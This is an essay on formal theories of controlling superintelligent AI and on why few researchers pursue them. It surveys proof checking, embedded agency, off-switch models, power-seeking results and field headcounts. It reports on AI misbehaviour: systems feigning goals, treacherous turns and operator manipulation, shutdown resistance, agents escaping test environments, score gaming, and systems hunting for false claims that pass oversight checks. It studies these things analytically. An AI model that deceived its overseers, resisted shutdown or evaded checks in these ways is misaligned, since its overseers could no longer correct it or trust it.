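Dalrymple and colleagues had relied on this difference between finding a proof and checking one. They wrote that a few hundred lines of code can be enough to check a proof, so people need not understand the proof or the system it concerns. The difference also weakens one of MIRI's reasons for doing the theory by hand. Soares and Fallenstein had argued that people can't safely delegate safety research to a machine that might deceive them. But people can accept a proof from a machine they don't trust at all if they know what the proof proves.

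Of the three components, the verifier gains the most. Microsoft first developed Lean to check software, and Lean FRO, the organisation that now maintains it, lists a verified privacy library that Amazon already uses in its cloud service. The high cost of verifying software should fall sharply if a model can do most of the work. Still, no prover can show that an unsafe network is safe, and no program can decide for every system whether it is safe. Ammann warns that a direct proof may be infeasible even for a network that does keep a power grid stable. She hopes that AI can instead find a compact certificate that is much easier to check, as the range from 10 to 100 litres was for the tank.

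The Riemann hypothesis was an unusually easy case for specification because people had already done the hard work of writing a formal statement of it. Lean can confirm that each step of a proof follows from the last, but experts must also check that the code states the right problem and contains no hidden assumptions, as International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* noted. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe the project that put the formal statement into Mathlib, and two tools could compare Alpöge's theorem with it. Nobody has a formal statement of "this system will not harm people" for such a tool to use.

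A powerful prover can make a poor specification more dangerous. If a programmer asks for a sorting program but specifies only that its output must be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list meets the specification, and the proof checker will accept the proof. Dalrymple says that a proof checker is much harder for an AI to cheat than a set of test cases, because a proof has to cover every case. But the checker protects only against programs that violate the specification. Winer seems to have had a similar worry at ARC, since he told ChatGPT not to use tricks that would evade the intent of his conjecture.

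The world model gains the least from AI help. Proving the Riemann hypothesis requires no world model, because a mathematical theorem holds whatever the world is like, but no theorem can show how much water a household uses. AI systems can help by collecting data and writing candidate models, as Dalrymple and colleagues expect. People would then have to judge those models by evidence, because a proof checker can't detect that an AI system has left out something relevant, such as the household's paddling pool, without saying so.

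## Where the formal models part from real systems

A single paddling pool can make a model of a water tank inaccurate. The other frameworks simplify far more, and they share five difficulties despite using different mathematics. The agent is separate from its world, its goal is given in advance, and people make only the kinds of mistake that are convenient to model. There is also no agreed definition of "harm" or "control", and no test can reproduce the gap in ability between people and a superintelligence.

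### An agent inside its world

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. AIXI is an agent of this kind, and so is the laundry robot, whose table has a row for the off switch but none for the computer that runs the robot. The paper contrasts Alexei with Emmy, who lives in the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she can't store a full model of it, and she is made of parts that she or anyone else could alter.

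One of Demski and Garrabrant's examples suggests that Emmy is not just Alexei with less memory, and that a faster computer would not solve her problems. An agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own program, which searches for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take the $5 I get *x*, and if I take the $10 I get *y*". If it finds a proof in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

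Let P be the sentence "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0". P looks false, but suppose it had a proof:

1. The agent would find the proof and take the $5.
2. The first half of P would then be true, since taking the $5 brings $5.
3. The second half would be true as well, because logicians count "if A, then B" as true whenever A is false, and the agent doesn't take the $10.
4. So if P has a proof, P is true.

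The agent can prove all this about itself, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove P, and it takes the $5. A short search would have missed the proof and left the agent with $10, so in this case more computing power leads to a worse choice. Löb's theorem also stops an agent from trusting its successors.

Most of the models so far raise the same problem, even though nobody expects a company to sell an agent that reasons like this. In these models, the agent is supposed to choose the action with the best consequences, which means asking what would happen if it did something it won't do. Alexei can ask this safely because his choice is not a fact about the game. There is no accepted account of how Emmy should ask it, since her choice is part of the world she is reasoning about. Probabilities don't solve the problem, because if she is certain that she won't take the $10, the usual formula for the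 expected value of taking it divides zero by zero.

### Goals that nobody wrote down

The laundry robot's designers specified its goal by writing 10, 7 and 0 into its table, but a trained network has only weights, and no programmer wrote a goal into them.

This is a problem for any proposal that edits the utility function. Utility indifference adds a term to U_N, which an engineer can't do if she can't find the function. She could add the term to the training score instead, but the system might not adopt the score as its goal. Soares and Fallenstein use humans as an example. Natural selection "intended" sex to be pleasurable only for the sake of reproduction, yet people who learn this don't suddenly find contraceptives abhorrent. Burden et al. describe a worse possibility, in which training happens to select a system that only pretends to care about the score.

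A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern shows that any agent whose choices meet a few consistency conditions acts as if it were maximising a utility function. The engineer Eric Drexler points out in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that even an agent that never does anything meets these conditions, as does one that values all outcomes equally, or one that acts only once and so has no chance to contradict itself. Predicting that a network will guard its off switch requires showing that it cares about what happens after its present task, and the theorem gives no reason to expect that.

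### The toddler and the undefined words

Models of the off switch usually treat people as perfectly rational, or as rational with random noise. The noise is easy to deal with. If a person makes the wrong decision 12% of the time, the robot can ask five times and follow the majority, which lowers the error rate to about 1.4% if the mistakes are independent.

Real people's mistakes are often biased in one direction. Demski and Garrabrant ask readers to imagine playing cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the game behind the off-switch model, with a toddler. The reader takes the AI's role, and the toddler is in the position humans would be in with a superintelligence. The toddler may be too irrational to count as pursuing anything, or it may be pursuing something that makes sense only on a mistaken picture of the world. The AI can also make the toddler seem to want almost anything by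 how it sets up the questions. Asking five times doesn't help if the AI chooses wording that determines the answer.

Whether an AI is under control depends on the definition. An assistant that gets a plan approved by telling its operator only carefully selected truths is manipulating the operator, so it is not corrigible in Soares and colleagues' sense. It still gets the maximum score for truthfulness in Nayebi's scheme, and it would pass Biyani and colleagues' shutdown tests if it stopped when told. Each definition suits the theorem or experiment it came with, so a proof of control in one framework may establish very little in another.

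"Harm" is no easier to define, and asking for "low impact" instead doesn't avoid the difficulty. Soares and Fallenstein ask how anyone could tell an agent not to affect the physical world when its own memory is physical.

### Tests without the gap

In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary search program to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. One solution used the tracks on its circuit board as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer, without using the capacitors a human engineer would have relied on. In a 2015 essay, MIRI notes that tests on a simulated board would have missed this problem if the simulation had included only the features the researchers thought relevant.

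A search program far simpler than any current AI had found a channel its designers had not considered. A superintelligence would presumably be much better at finding such channels than its testers, and the testers can't reproduce that gap in an experiment. They can put a weak model in charge of a stronger one and see what goes wrong, but they will still more or less understand both models.

A reader's comment on the essay *MIRI's Approach* proposes approaching the gap gradually. Developers would begin testing with something like "a population of 100 child like AGIs" and propagate the safest designs as the population grew larger and more intelligent. This should catch any fault that appears early. But it selects for designs that look safe to people, so it could miss a system planning a treacherous turn.

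### The cases side by side

The last column of the table lists the conditions that a present-day language model, or the people using it, would have to meet for each result to apply.

| Case | Assumption that carries it | Result | What would have to hold for a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizing resources (Benson-Tilsen and Soares) | the agent foresees every plan's result and values only how each region ends up | it takes resources from people if they improve its results elsewhere | it has a goal about the state of the world and doesn't mind how it gets there |
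| Power-seeking (Turner and colleagues) | the agent chooses optimally; all shuffles of the rewards count equally | most shuffles favour staying on | training picks goals roughly as a random shuffle would |
| AIXI and the delusion box | reward is the goal | by Ring and Orseau's argument, the agent deceives itself for full reward | it still pursues reward after training and can reach whatever produces it |
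| Utility indifference (Soares and colleagues) | designers can write the utility function and add a term | the agent gains nothing by touching its switch, but won't pay to preserve its shutdown behaviour | someone can find or install such a function in the network |
| The off-switch game | the robot's beliefs are sound and the person rarely errs | the robot defers | its uncertainty about people's wishes is accurate and governs what it does |
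| Safe interruption (Orseau and Armstrong) | an off-policy learner; interruptions are not too frequent | it learns the policy it would have learned without them | developers train it this way, and its training text has not already taught it to avoid interruptions |
| Containment proof (Alfonseca and colleagues) | the checker must be right about every program | no such checker exists | nothing more, but people must need a checker for all programs and not just for this one |
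| Gridworlds (Leike and colleagues) | the visible reward omits part of what the designers want | agents disabled a switch and gamed their scores | its behaviour in a tiny grid predicts its behaviour at work |
| Guaranteed safe AI (Dalrymple and colleagues) | the world model and specification are right | a limit on the chance of harm | someone can write both for everything its outputs might affect |

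A mismatch between a real system and a formal model's assumptions weakens the reassuring results as much as the alarming ones. If a language model has no lasting goals, the theorem about seizing resources doesn't apply to it, though it may be dangerous for some other reason. Its developers can't rely on utility indifference if it has no utility function that anyone can edit. A sceptic who dismisses Bostrom because real systems aren't maximisers also has to give up several of the proposed remedies.

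Of the assumptions in the power-seeking row, optimality is the lesser worry, since Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) does not rely on it. The equal weighting is harder to defend. Burden et al. report an objection from the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who compares it to counting the ways of designing an aeroplane, most of which leave a window open. If a plane has 100 windows, only one arrangement in about 10^30 has them all shut, yet designers choose it every time. Burden et al. think it unclear whether developers will select as firmly against dangerous subgoals. These may be harder to rule out than open windows because a capable system might hide them.

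### Chess as a precedent

Some researchers accept these gaps and still want to develop the idealised model first. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a programmer complaining to a theorist that nobody could run the theorist's model. The theorist replies that the model is meant to explain something that will also turn up in programs people do run, not to be run itself.

The usual precedent is chess. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) calculated that searching the whole tree of moves would be hopeless. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, and 40 moves by each side give 10^120 possible games. A machine that checked a million games a second would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move.

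Shannon's practical program would instead stop after a few moves and score the resulting positions with a rough formula that counts a queen as 9, a rook as 5, a bishop or knight as 3 and a pawn as 1. This score replaces the result that the full search would have found. By MIRI's count, Deep Blue, the program that beat the human world champion, came 46 years after Shannon's paper.

MIRI uses the precedent to choose problems, by asking what people would still be unable to solve "even if the challenge were far simpler". If a programmer had a computer the size of Jupiter and a box that shows pictures, asks questions about them and scores the answers, she could write a cut-down version of AIXI that learned to give the highest-scoring answers. (The box has to be indestructible, or the program's best plan may be to open it and change the score.) But if she wants the computer to make as much diamond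 as possible, the world provides no such score, and she is stuck on the problem of ontology identification. MIRI concludes that some of the concepts are missing. The commenter concluded instead that if a problem still looks impossibly hard with that much computing power, perhaps the assumptions behind it are wrong.

The comparison with chess also makes the control problem look easier than it is. Shannon chose chess partly because its moves and goal are "sharply defined", whereas the control problem has no defined set of moves and no agreed goal. MIRI could fairly answer that it proposes to supply those definitions, but Shannon didn't have to do that, so his success is weak evidence that MIRI's work can succeed. He could also settle for a machine that played tolerably well, because its blunders would only lose it a game.

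Demski and Garrabrant, who side with the theorists, also warn that the feature that makes a model impossible to run sometimes makes it too unlike the thing it should explain. A version of AIXI that needs less computation wouldn't be enough for Emmy, because she also has problems that AIXI never meets, such as the $5 note. They would still use idealised models, but of Emmy.

### Superintelligence as a collection of services

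Drexler thinks agents are the wrong place to start. In his view, the rational agent began as an idealised human decision maker, and people who apply it to AI tend to bring in assumptions from biology. They picture a system that exists as an individual, learns from its own experience, runs continuously and has goals in the wider world. Engineers can build systems without any of these traits. They can train a system on data from many sources, copy it as a file and run it only when someone has a task for it.

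Drexler gives the example of translation. A superb translator would need to know a lot about psychology, history and chemistry, but its task is to turn one text into another. If developers optimise it for quality and efficiency, it will use its computation for translating and none for strategy. Bostrom himself holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, which he calls the *orthogonality thesis*. It follows that a superintelligent system could have a goal as small as translating a single page. Drexler imagines a vast range of such services, some of which develop and test new ones. Together they could do what people want from a superintelligent agent, and AI technology would keep improving without any system having to rewrite itself.

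A collection of rational services need not amount to one large rational agent, and Drexler calls the case that it must "extraordinarily weak". Suppose three services rank plans A, B and C, and the collection prefers one plan to another if most of the services do. The rankings, from best to worst, are A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two services prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each service's preferences are consistent, but no utility function can represent the collection's preferences, because it would have to assign A a higher value than A itself.

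Drexler acknowledges that people could combine services into a dangerous agent, and he is concerned that one could emerge unintentionally. He also expects people to want some systems that plan and act in the world. He thinks models of rational agents remain useful for these systems, for example in identifying which combinations of design and task carry the classic risks.

Others doubt that AI will remain a collection of services. Burden et al. cite Richard Ngo's argument that many complex tasks don't split easily into parts. They add that in deep learning, one system trained on a whole task tends to outperform a system assembled from parts, so companies would have a commercial reason to build general agents as soon as they could. The writer Gwern Branwen makes a similar case for systems with goals, which he expects to learn better too, because a system that is good at choosing actions can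 also choose what to learn from.

### Agents built on language models

Drexler's picture matches real systems poorly on generality. Developers trained general networks instead of assembling separate, superb systems for translation, programming and mathematics. Users get different services from the same network by changing the instructions. Burden et al. already described such models in 2023 as the first to approach general-purpose systems.

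However, a general network need not have a general goal, and in this respect the agents of 2025 and 2026 look more like Drexler's services. They work on a task that a user supplies, and the task has an end. In the shutdown tests, a clear instruction usually stopped the resistance, and some of the remaining resistance was aimed at finishing the current task. That resembles the reasoning in Bostrom's argument, but applied to a task lasting a few hours.

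The theorists can cite the agents that reached outside computer systems during tests in 2026. AIXI's formula assumes that an agent interacts with the world only through a fixed channel, but these agents had other routes because the computers running the tests were themselves part of the world. These escapes support Demski and Garrabrant's complaint about the older models. They give less support to the view that theory has to come first, since engineers can describe such an escape and look for the next one without a theory of embedded agency.

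Language models owe very little to MIRI's theory, but their success does not refute MIRI's position. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledged in 2014 that developers might reach superintelligence with heuristics that nobody properly understood. They thought it unlikely that anyone could then align such a system with human interests, and current agents are too weak to provide a test of that view.

Drexler's case also depends on choices that companies can reverse. The laundry robot leaves its switch alone in a one-hour shift but blocks it in a two-hour one. A language model that answers a question and stops is close to the translator. If a company keeps the same weights but gives the model a memory that lasts for months, a budget, permission to start other agents and a job with no end, the company will have built something much closer to the agent in the theorems.

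## Why so few researchers have worked on the problem

AI safety has grown a great deal since Bostrom's book, but few researchers work on the formal study of how to control a superintelligence. According to *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), about 600 people were working full time on technical AI safety in 2025. Only 13 of them worked at organisations it classes as agent foundations (MIRI's kind of theory), theoretical research or provable safety.

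### People and money

The field was tiny in 2015. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the yearly budgets of MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom worked, at about $1 million each. Open Philanthropy, a funder that was then part of GiveWell, carried out the inquiry and concluded that very few of the people giving the subject their attention had real expertise in machine learning.

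The Future of Life Institute's grants that summer came to about $7 million for 37 teams, or roughly $190,000 each for up to three years. Applicants had asked for nearly $100 million. Many of the winners weren't working on superintelligence. Michael Webb studied the economic effects of AI, Heather Roff studied autonomous weapons, and Peter Asaro studied who should be liable when a robot breaks the law. FLI recommended $1.5 million for Bostrom, but the money was for a centre on strategy and policy.

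Technical safety staff then grew to about 300 in 2022 and 600 in 2025, by the estimates in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis*, and another 500 people worked on policy, governance and advocacy. Adding up its entries for active technical organisations gives this breakdown:

| Kind of work | Full-time staff, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Mixed safety research, mostly empirical | 190 |
| Interpretability (working out what happens inside a network) | 122 |
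| Evaluations | 100 |
| Safety of language models | 82 |
| AI control, multi-agent and interdisciplinary work | 32 |
| Safety of reinforcement learning | 29 |
| Security | 21 |
| Agent foundations, other theory and provable safety | 13 |
| Other | 15 |

These numbers are rough, because the author looked at staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications and then made what he calls an intuitive guess. Readers thought the figures for Anthropic (40) and Google DeepMind (30) were too low. ARIA counts as one person, although it funds teams elsewhere. Some theorists are listed under other headings. Timaeus, which applies a branch of mathematics called singular learning theory to neural networks, is under interpretability, and Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley is under reinforcement learning. Counting everyone at both as a theorist would raise the number of theorists from 13 to 31, which is still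 only 5% of the field.

This list doesn't show how many of the other 590 people work on controlling a superintelligence. Someone who studies how language models deceive their users may be worried about a treacherous turn, or may just want a more reliable product. Counting papers is no easier, because much of the formal work came out as institute reports and forum posts.

### Four organisations

MIRI, which wrote the first agenda for this kind of theory, has largely stopped working on it. In 2016 it added an agenda for AI that resembles present-day machine learning, which Taylor's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* explains to a general audience. In 2020 it told supporters that the main research programme it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. Early in 2024 it put policy and public communication ahead of research because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed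 in time. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis* lists MIRI's ten-person technical side as closed in 2024 and counts five people in its advocacy work.

OpenAI made the most explicit attempt by a large company to solve the problem. In July 2023 it set up a Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, gave it four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning a superintelligence, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's work was mostly experimental. In its best-known study, it trained GPT-4 on answers from a much weaker model and found that GPT-4 outperformed that model. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024 and OpenAI disbanded the team, ten months into its four years. Leike said publicly that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety and that his team had struggled to get computing power.

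The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has stayed with theory. It paused hiring in January 2024 and had four staff in the 2025 count. Antena 3 reported that it had eight by late 2026. But headcount may be becoming a less reliable measure of research capacity. Mike Winer was directing eight AI agents doing research for him while he waited two hours for ChatGPT to work on his conjecture.

A team at the British government's AI Security Institute ran the Alignment Project, a £30 million research programme. In June 2026 some of the team joined people from Timaeus to found a nonprofit called Sequent, now Resolution. Clark (2026) reported the launch in *Import AI 461* under the founders' phrase "alignment is not on track". The founding announcement, *Resolution (fka Sequent)*, says that no large organisation in alignment focuses on theory. Resolution wants 40 to 80 staff within two years and hopes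 to raise an initial $100–150 million, more than all the 2015 applicants together requested.

### Eight explanations

People have offered many reasons for the shortage of researchers. These reasons could all be true, but each would leave different evidence in the record.

| Explanation | What we should find if it matters |
|---|---|
| There was no system to experiment on | research grows once capable systems exist |
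| The problem was too vague to publish on | researchers take up whichever parts someone has defined |
| Researchers doubted that the danger was real or near | people who expect advanced AI soon do the work, and more join as forecasts shorten |
| The subject was bad for a reputation | endorsements by respected scientists bring people in |
| Other work paid better | grants attract many applicants, and safety grows more slowly than the rest of AI |
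| Present models absorbed the effort | safety research grows while theory stays small |
| Researchers thought control impossible | people who stay away give this as their reason |
| Researchers expect AI to do the work | people postpone theory, but only since automation became plausible |

Open Philanthropy tried to learn why mainstream computer scientists hadn't engaged with the arguments, but stopped when it heard that FLI was planning a conference on the subject. It did look hard for good arguments against preparing for the risk, including by approaching senior computer scientists, but was mostly unconvinced by what it found. Many critics were answering a weaker claim about conscious machines with hostile feelings, rather than the claim that a machine might do harm by faithfully pursuing a badly specified goal. The inquiry is therefore better evidence of computer scientists' neglect of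 the arguments than of the reasons for it. Open Philanthropy was also not entirely detached, since it had been talking to MIRI for years and a GiveWell analyst had previously run MIRI.

Jeff Kaufman, a programmer, spent most of July 2017 asking researchers about superintelligence risk, and sorted their opinions into three groups in *Superintelligence Risk Project Update* (2017). He thought most machine-learning researchers believed AGI was too far away for anyone to make progress on its safety. Others, especially those trying to build AGI, wanted to make current systems safer because they expected AGI to resemble them, or at least expected the lessons to carry over. The third view, that safety needs a theoretical foundation first, was mainly MIRI's and was fairly popular among effective altruists. Kaufman's sample was small and unsystematic, but he asked people for their reasons, which surveys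 rarely do.

### Nothing to test and nothing to define

Kaufman interviewed Michael Littman, a computer science professor at Brown University. In *Conversation with Michael Littman* (2017), Littman worries that people concerned about AI risk make deductions that are consistent with one another but untested in the world. Since nobody can tell whether this is progress, he says, it probably isn't. In *Superintelligence Risk Project* (2017), Kaufman reports that machine-learning researchers who knew of MIRI's approach were generally negative about it for this reason. He largely agreed, having read a lot of academic computer science that did little for engineering.

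The timing of the field's growth fits this explanation. The number of safety researchers rose slowly from 2010 to 2020 and quickly afterwards, as large language models gave them something to study. But most of the newcomers did experiments, and the number of theorists didn't grow comparably. Proving a theorem about utility indifference had never required a capable system. So the lack of systems helps explain why safety research as a whole was small in 2015, but not why its formal part was still so small ten years later.

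Researchers now have systems to test, but that also hasn't settled the worry about feedback. Cold Takes' *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* expresses the wish that AI safety research could work as car safety research mostly does, where researchers test a design, try another if the test goes badly, and relax if it goes well. It then gives four reasons why apparent success with AI can mislead. Littman distrusted theory because nobody could check it, and a safety test that a capable system may recognise deserves some of the same distrust.

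Vagueness would also keep researchers away, since a doctoral student needs a question whose answer examiners will recognise. Eden (2016) concluded in *The Singularity Controversy*, after nearly a decade of conferences and edited books on the subject, that people in the debate often meant different things by "singularity" and that even "artificial intelligence" had no stable meaning. Formal work on control has to begin by choosing definitions, which *Resolution (fka Sequent)* says may be the hardest part of mathematics.

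The problems researchers did take up support this explanation. Littman was working on how to specify what people want from a machine, which he called a great research problem. He valued it because it would be useful straight away, and didn't think it would help with AGI. The 2015 grants show the same preference for questions already studied in existing fields, such as program verification, explaining a system's decisions, and inferring preferences from behaviour.

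Outsiders still find the theory hard to get into. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) describes a visitor who had known ARC as unusually abstract and had found interpretability more concrete and approachable. Antena 3 reports that Winer filled a whiteboard with equations for some mathematicians from Berkeley and asked whether any of it made sense. They looked at him in silence, so he decided to explain what ARC was trying to do. But ARC's kind of research has begun to produce conjectures in complexity theory, which a specialist could try to prove without having any opinion about superintelligence. If vagueness is a serious obstacle, exact conjectures like these should attract more people than general appeals do.

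### Doubt about the danger

When FLI awarded its grants, most AI researchers thought the machines in question were decades away. AI Impacts reports that in a 2016 survey, the median answer to one version of the question gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2057. The term roughly means machines that can do people's jobs at least as well as people. A student who was 25 in 2016 and believed the median answer would have expected to be 66 by then. Earlier surveys had given dates between 2035 and 2050. Slate Star Codex reports that 352 of the 1,634 experts the organisers approached replied, so the result may not represent the rest.

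A distant date isn't by itself a reason to ignore a problem. Open Philanthropy pointed out that many of the experts in an earlier survey gave a 10% chance of such machines within ten years. Kaufman first guessed that people's willingness to work on the risk depended on how far off they thought AGI was, in years or in remaining technical work. About a week later, in *Superintelligence Risk Project Update II* (2017), he said this was incorrect.

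Littman's answers suggest that AGI's distance wasn't the only reason so few researchers worked on the problem. He thought AGI needed many conceptual breakthroughs, so nobody could know what it would look like, and work on its safety would be guesswork. Kaufman then asked what he would want people to do if current techniques were enough and only engineering remained. Littman found this hard to imagine, but thought he still probably wouldn't rank loss of control among the most urgent problems. He also objected to treating intelligence as a physical quantity, like energy, that people could extrapolate far beyond anything they had observed.

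*AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) classifies doubts about AI risk and compares them with scepticism about other scientific findings. The comparison is a little unfair to Littman, who was complaining about a lack of evidence rather than rejecting existing evidence.

By 2026 this explanation had lost much of its force, at least inside the companies building the most capable systems. Singh (2026), in *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?*, quotes the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and says his company does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, believes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. People who say this don't doubt that the problem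 is real or near, so if their companies employ few theorists, it must be for some other reason.

### Reputation

Ridicule can keep people away from a subject they privately take seriously. Eden complained that critics of AI worries were attacking the debate itself as illegitimate. They called it the "Rapture of the Nerds", and an American think tank accused Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking of being "fear-mongering luddites". Critics also kept refuting the plot of *The Terminator*, although nearly everyone who had written seriously about the risk had rejected it too.

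Kaufman found a precedent in Open Philanthropy's notes on two other young fields, cryonics and molecular nanotechnology. In his reading, enthusiasts popularised both before either had any scientific success. Scientists in neighbouring fields then became hostile, the people who could have done the technical work stayed away, and little progress followed. In 2017 he thought the same could happen with superintelligence, and he wanted safety work to develop within machine learning so that researchers wouldn't dismiss it as something for cranks.

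Some evidence suggests that endorsements helped. Open Philanthropy says that mainstream computer scientists had given the risk limited attention before FLI's open letter of January 2015. The letter's signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and the founders of DeepMind, and about 300 teams applied for grants within months. But Musk put up $10 million in the same month, so it is unclear from the applications whether respectability or money mattered more. Open Philanthropy was also unsure whether the signatories meant to support research on loss of control, which was one of many items in the document accompanying the letter.

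Several of Kaufman's interviewees would speak only anonymously, and one withdrew an interview after a long exchange about the draft. That suggests the subject was delicate, though people have many other reasons to keep casual remarks out of print. The stigma has clearly weakened since. Daniel Murfet gave up a tenured post in pure mathematics to direct research at Timaeus, and is now one of Resolution's founders. If any stigma survives, it probably affects MIRI's kind of theory more than experiments, because the safety research that grew was the kind that machine-learning researchers already respected.

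### Money and the pull of present models

In 2015, FLI's applicants received about 7% of the money they asked for, so there were many more proposals than FLI could fund. Some proposals were no doubt for research the applicants wanted to do anyway, described in the funder's terms. Even so, the figures suggest that some researchers were willing to do the work. The position has since reversed, and *Resolution (fka Sequent)* names a shortage of experienced people to found organisations as one of the bottlenecks to spending the money available.

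It is harder to show that industry outbid safety for talent. A reader of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis* compared its estimate of 21% annual growth in technical safety staff with growth of perhaps 30–40% among people making AI more capable. The 21% figure is doubtful because the method assumes that every organisation has always had its present number of staff, which inflates the early counts. Another reader, who was in the field in 2015, thought that at most 30 people were doing such research then. Growth from 30 to 604 in ten years is 35% a year, about the same as the estimate for people making AI more capable. Equal growth rates would still leave safety with far fewer people, but they don't suggest that it was losing the competition for new recruits.

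Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, gave Kaufman a subtler version of the argument in 2017. He said that research on safety and transparency is useful in the short run but more useful in the long run, so organisations will tend to underinvest in it. He added that there were many more promising directions than researchers, and that what people explored depended heavily on what interested them. If so, a field can stay small because talented people are more interested in other work, without anyone having considered the field and rejected it.

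Of the reasons listed, the draw of working on current models best explains how researchers are distributed across the field. In the 2025 count, nearly 500 of the 604 people are in the four largest categories, which consist mostly of experiments on existing systems. Resolution's founders write that safety research at AI companies "has collapsed into too few total bets", most of them purely empirical. Someone may join a company that has promised to let them try another approach, then find it hard to resist urgent work on current systems. The founders expect to be drawn to that work too, and give this as one reason for staying independent.

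Employers can't be the whole explanation, however. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta together account for only 90 of the 604, and most of the people outside these companies study existing models too. Many presumably consider this the most useful work.

Christiano partly agrees with them. In *Returning to ARC*, he praises current alignment research as great work and sorts most of it into three kinds: shaping how models generalise from their training, preventing them from doing harm through monitoring and control, and detecting misalignment. He also says his 2016 writing put too much weight on inventing new methods, and that scientific understanding should be the large majority of alignment research. He still wants "a bit of effort" to go to the most promising fundamentally new methods, which he thinks the field undervalues. On this view, the field should do more theory than it does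 now, but theory would still not be most of its work.

### Impossible, or a job for machines

There is little evidence that researchers stayed away because they thought control was impossible. Eden did report that research on controlling agents cleverer than their makers had found it "difficult if not impossible". He added that formal methods had shown how hard it is to guarantee that a program does what its designers want, although computer scientists had already verified seL4 against its specification. But none of Kaufman's three groups held that the problem had no solution, and Littman's objection was that it was too early to work on it. The 2025 count individually lists Yampolskiy, who has argued for impossibility at greatest length, as a full-time technical safety researcher, so the belief hasn't stopped him from working in the field. MIRI came closest to leaving on these grounds when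 it changed course, but the reason it gave was lack of time.

The hope that AI will do the research is more recent, so it can't explain why so few people worked on the problem in 2015. The Superalignment team's plan already centred on building an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one, then running a great many copies. Pachocki proposes something similar, with people remaining in the loop as the systems improve. Anyone who expects this to work may think a year of slow human theorising in 2026 is a poor use of time.

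Resolution is also betting on automation, but draws the opposite conclusion about theory. Its founders think automated alignment research may have become possible because coding agents have been able to run experiments since late 2025 and AI systems have begun to do research mathematics, including settling a well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. But the systems lack the judgment to choose which theorem to prove or which experiment to run. They also make mistakes, and mistakes of judgment are hard to catch.

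Theoretical checks are supposed to catch some of the false claims that experiments miss. Suppose AI agents claim 1,000 advances, of which 50 are real. An experimental check that passes 90% of the real advances and 10% of the others leaves 45 real advances among 140, so most of the claims that pass are false. If a theoretical check has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the experimental check's, using both leaves about 40 real advances among 50. But the mistakes may not be independent. A system trying to mislead its supervisors would look for false claims that pass both checks, which is why MIRI refused in its agenda to leave such problems to machines.

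Christiano's objection is about timing. If current methods fail, he expects slowing development to gain people months or years, not decades. In his view, that period will be chaotic, with AI systems speeding everything up and immediate threats taking most of people's attention. The systems may be very good at tasks people can score and still give plausible but worthless answers to conceptual questions. He expects AI to help, but not enough to make preparation irrelevant. ARC is hiring someone to automate as much of its research as possible.

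### The case that little work was enough

Some of the people who thought most carefully about the problem concluded that only a few researchers should be working on it. Kaufman ended his project unsure whether AI risk deserved high priority. He thought the research would be somewhat more efficient later, when people knew more about the systems and were less likely to study something irrelevant, and that it would also appeal more to existing researchers then. For the time being he favoured slow and steady growth. Two years earlier, Open Philanthropy had also raised the possibility that other people might do the most important work once the risks were closer and easier to understand, which would make early efforts redundant.

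*AN #80*, a newsletter on alignment research, summarises conversations with four optimistic researchers, including Christiano and Rohin Shah, who expected that someone would solve AI safety "by default". They found the traditional arguments for the risk relatively unconvincing and thought sudden jumps in capability were unlikely. They also expected the machine-learning community to try to fix the problem as evidence of it accumulated.

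Shah's estimate of about a 90% chance that things would go well became a popular summary of this position, though people have quoted it with different meanings. As a comment under *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism* points out, the original question was whether things would go well without additional intervention "by us". A headline shortened this to AI systems being safe without additional intervention. The original estimate allows for a great deal of safety research by other people. It supports the view that one small community's extra efforts were unlikely to be decisive, but it doesn't imply that the world could do without the research.

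Others think the world has more time than the debate assumes. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes inventing a capability from getting organisations to use it, and argues that AI spreads slowly where mistakes are dangerous. If so, institutions will have a chance to notice and correct failures before they hand anything vital over to AI. Antena 3 reports that professional forecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI below 1%, and that some outsiders regard the Berkeley researchers as an echo chamber of people who live and work together and share gloomy predictions.

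The optimists' prediction about the machine-learning community has come half true. Researchers did move into safety as the evidence grew, most of them without using theories of ideal agents. This supports the case for waiting. But Hubinger and Pachocki work at the places where the default solution was supposed to appear, and both say it hasn't appeared yet. Christiano, one of the four optimists, now leads the best-known theoretical group.

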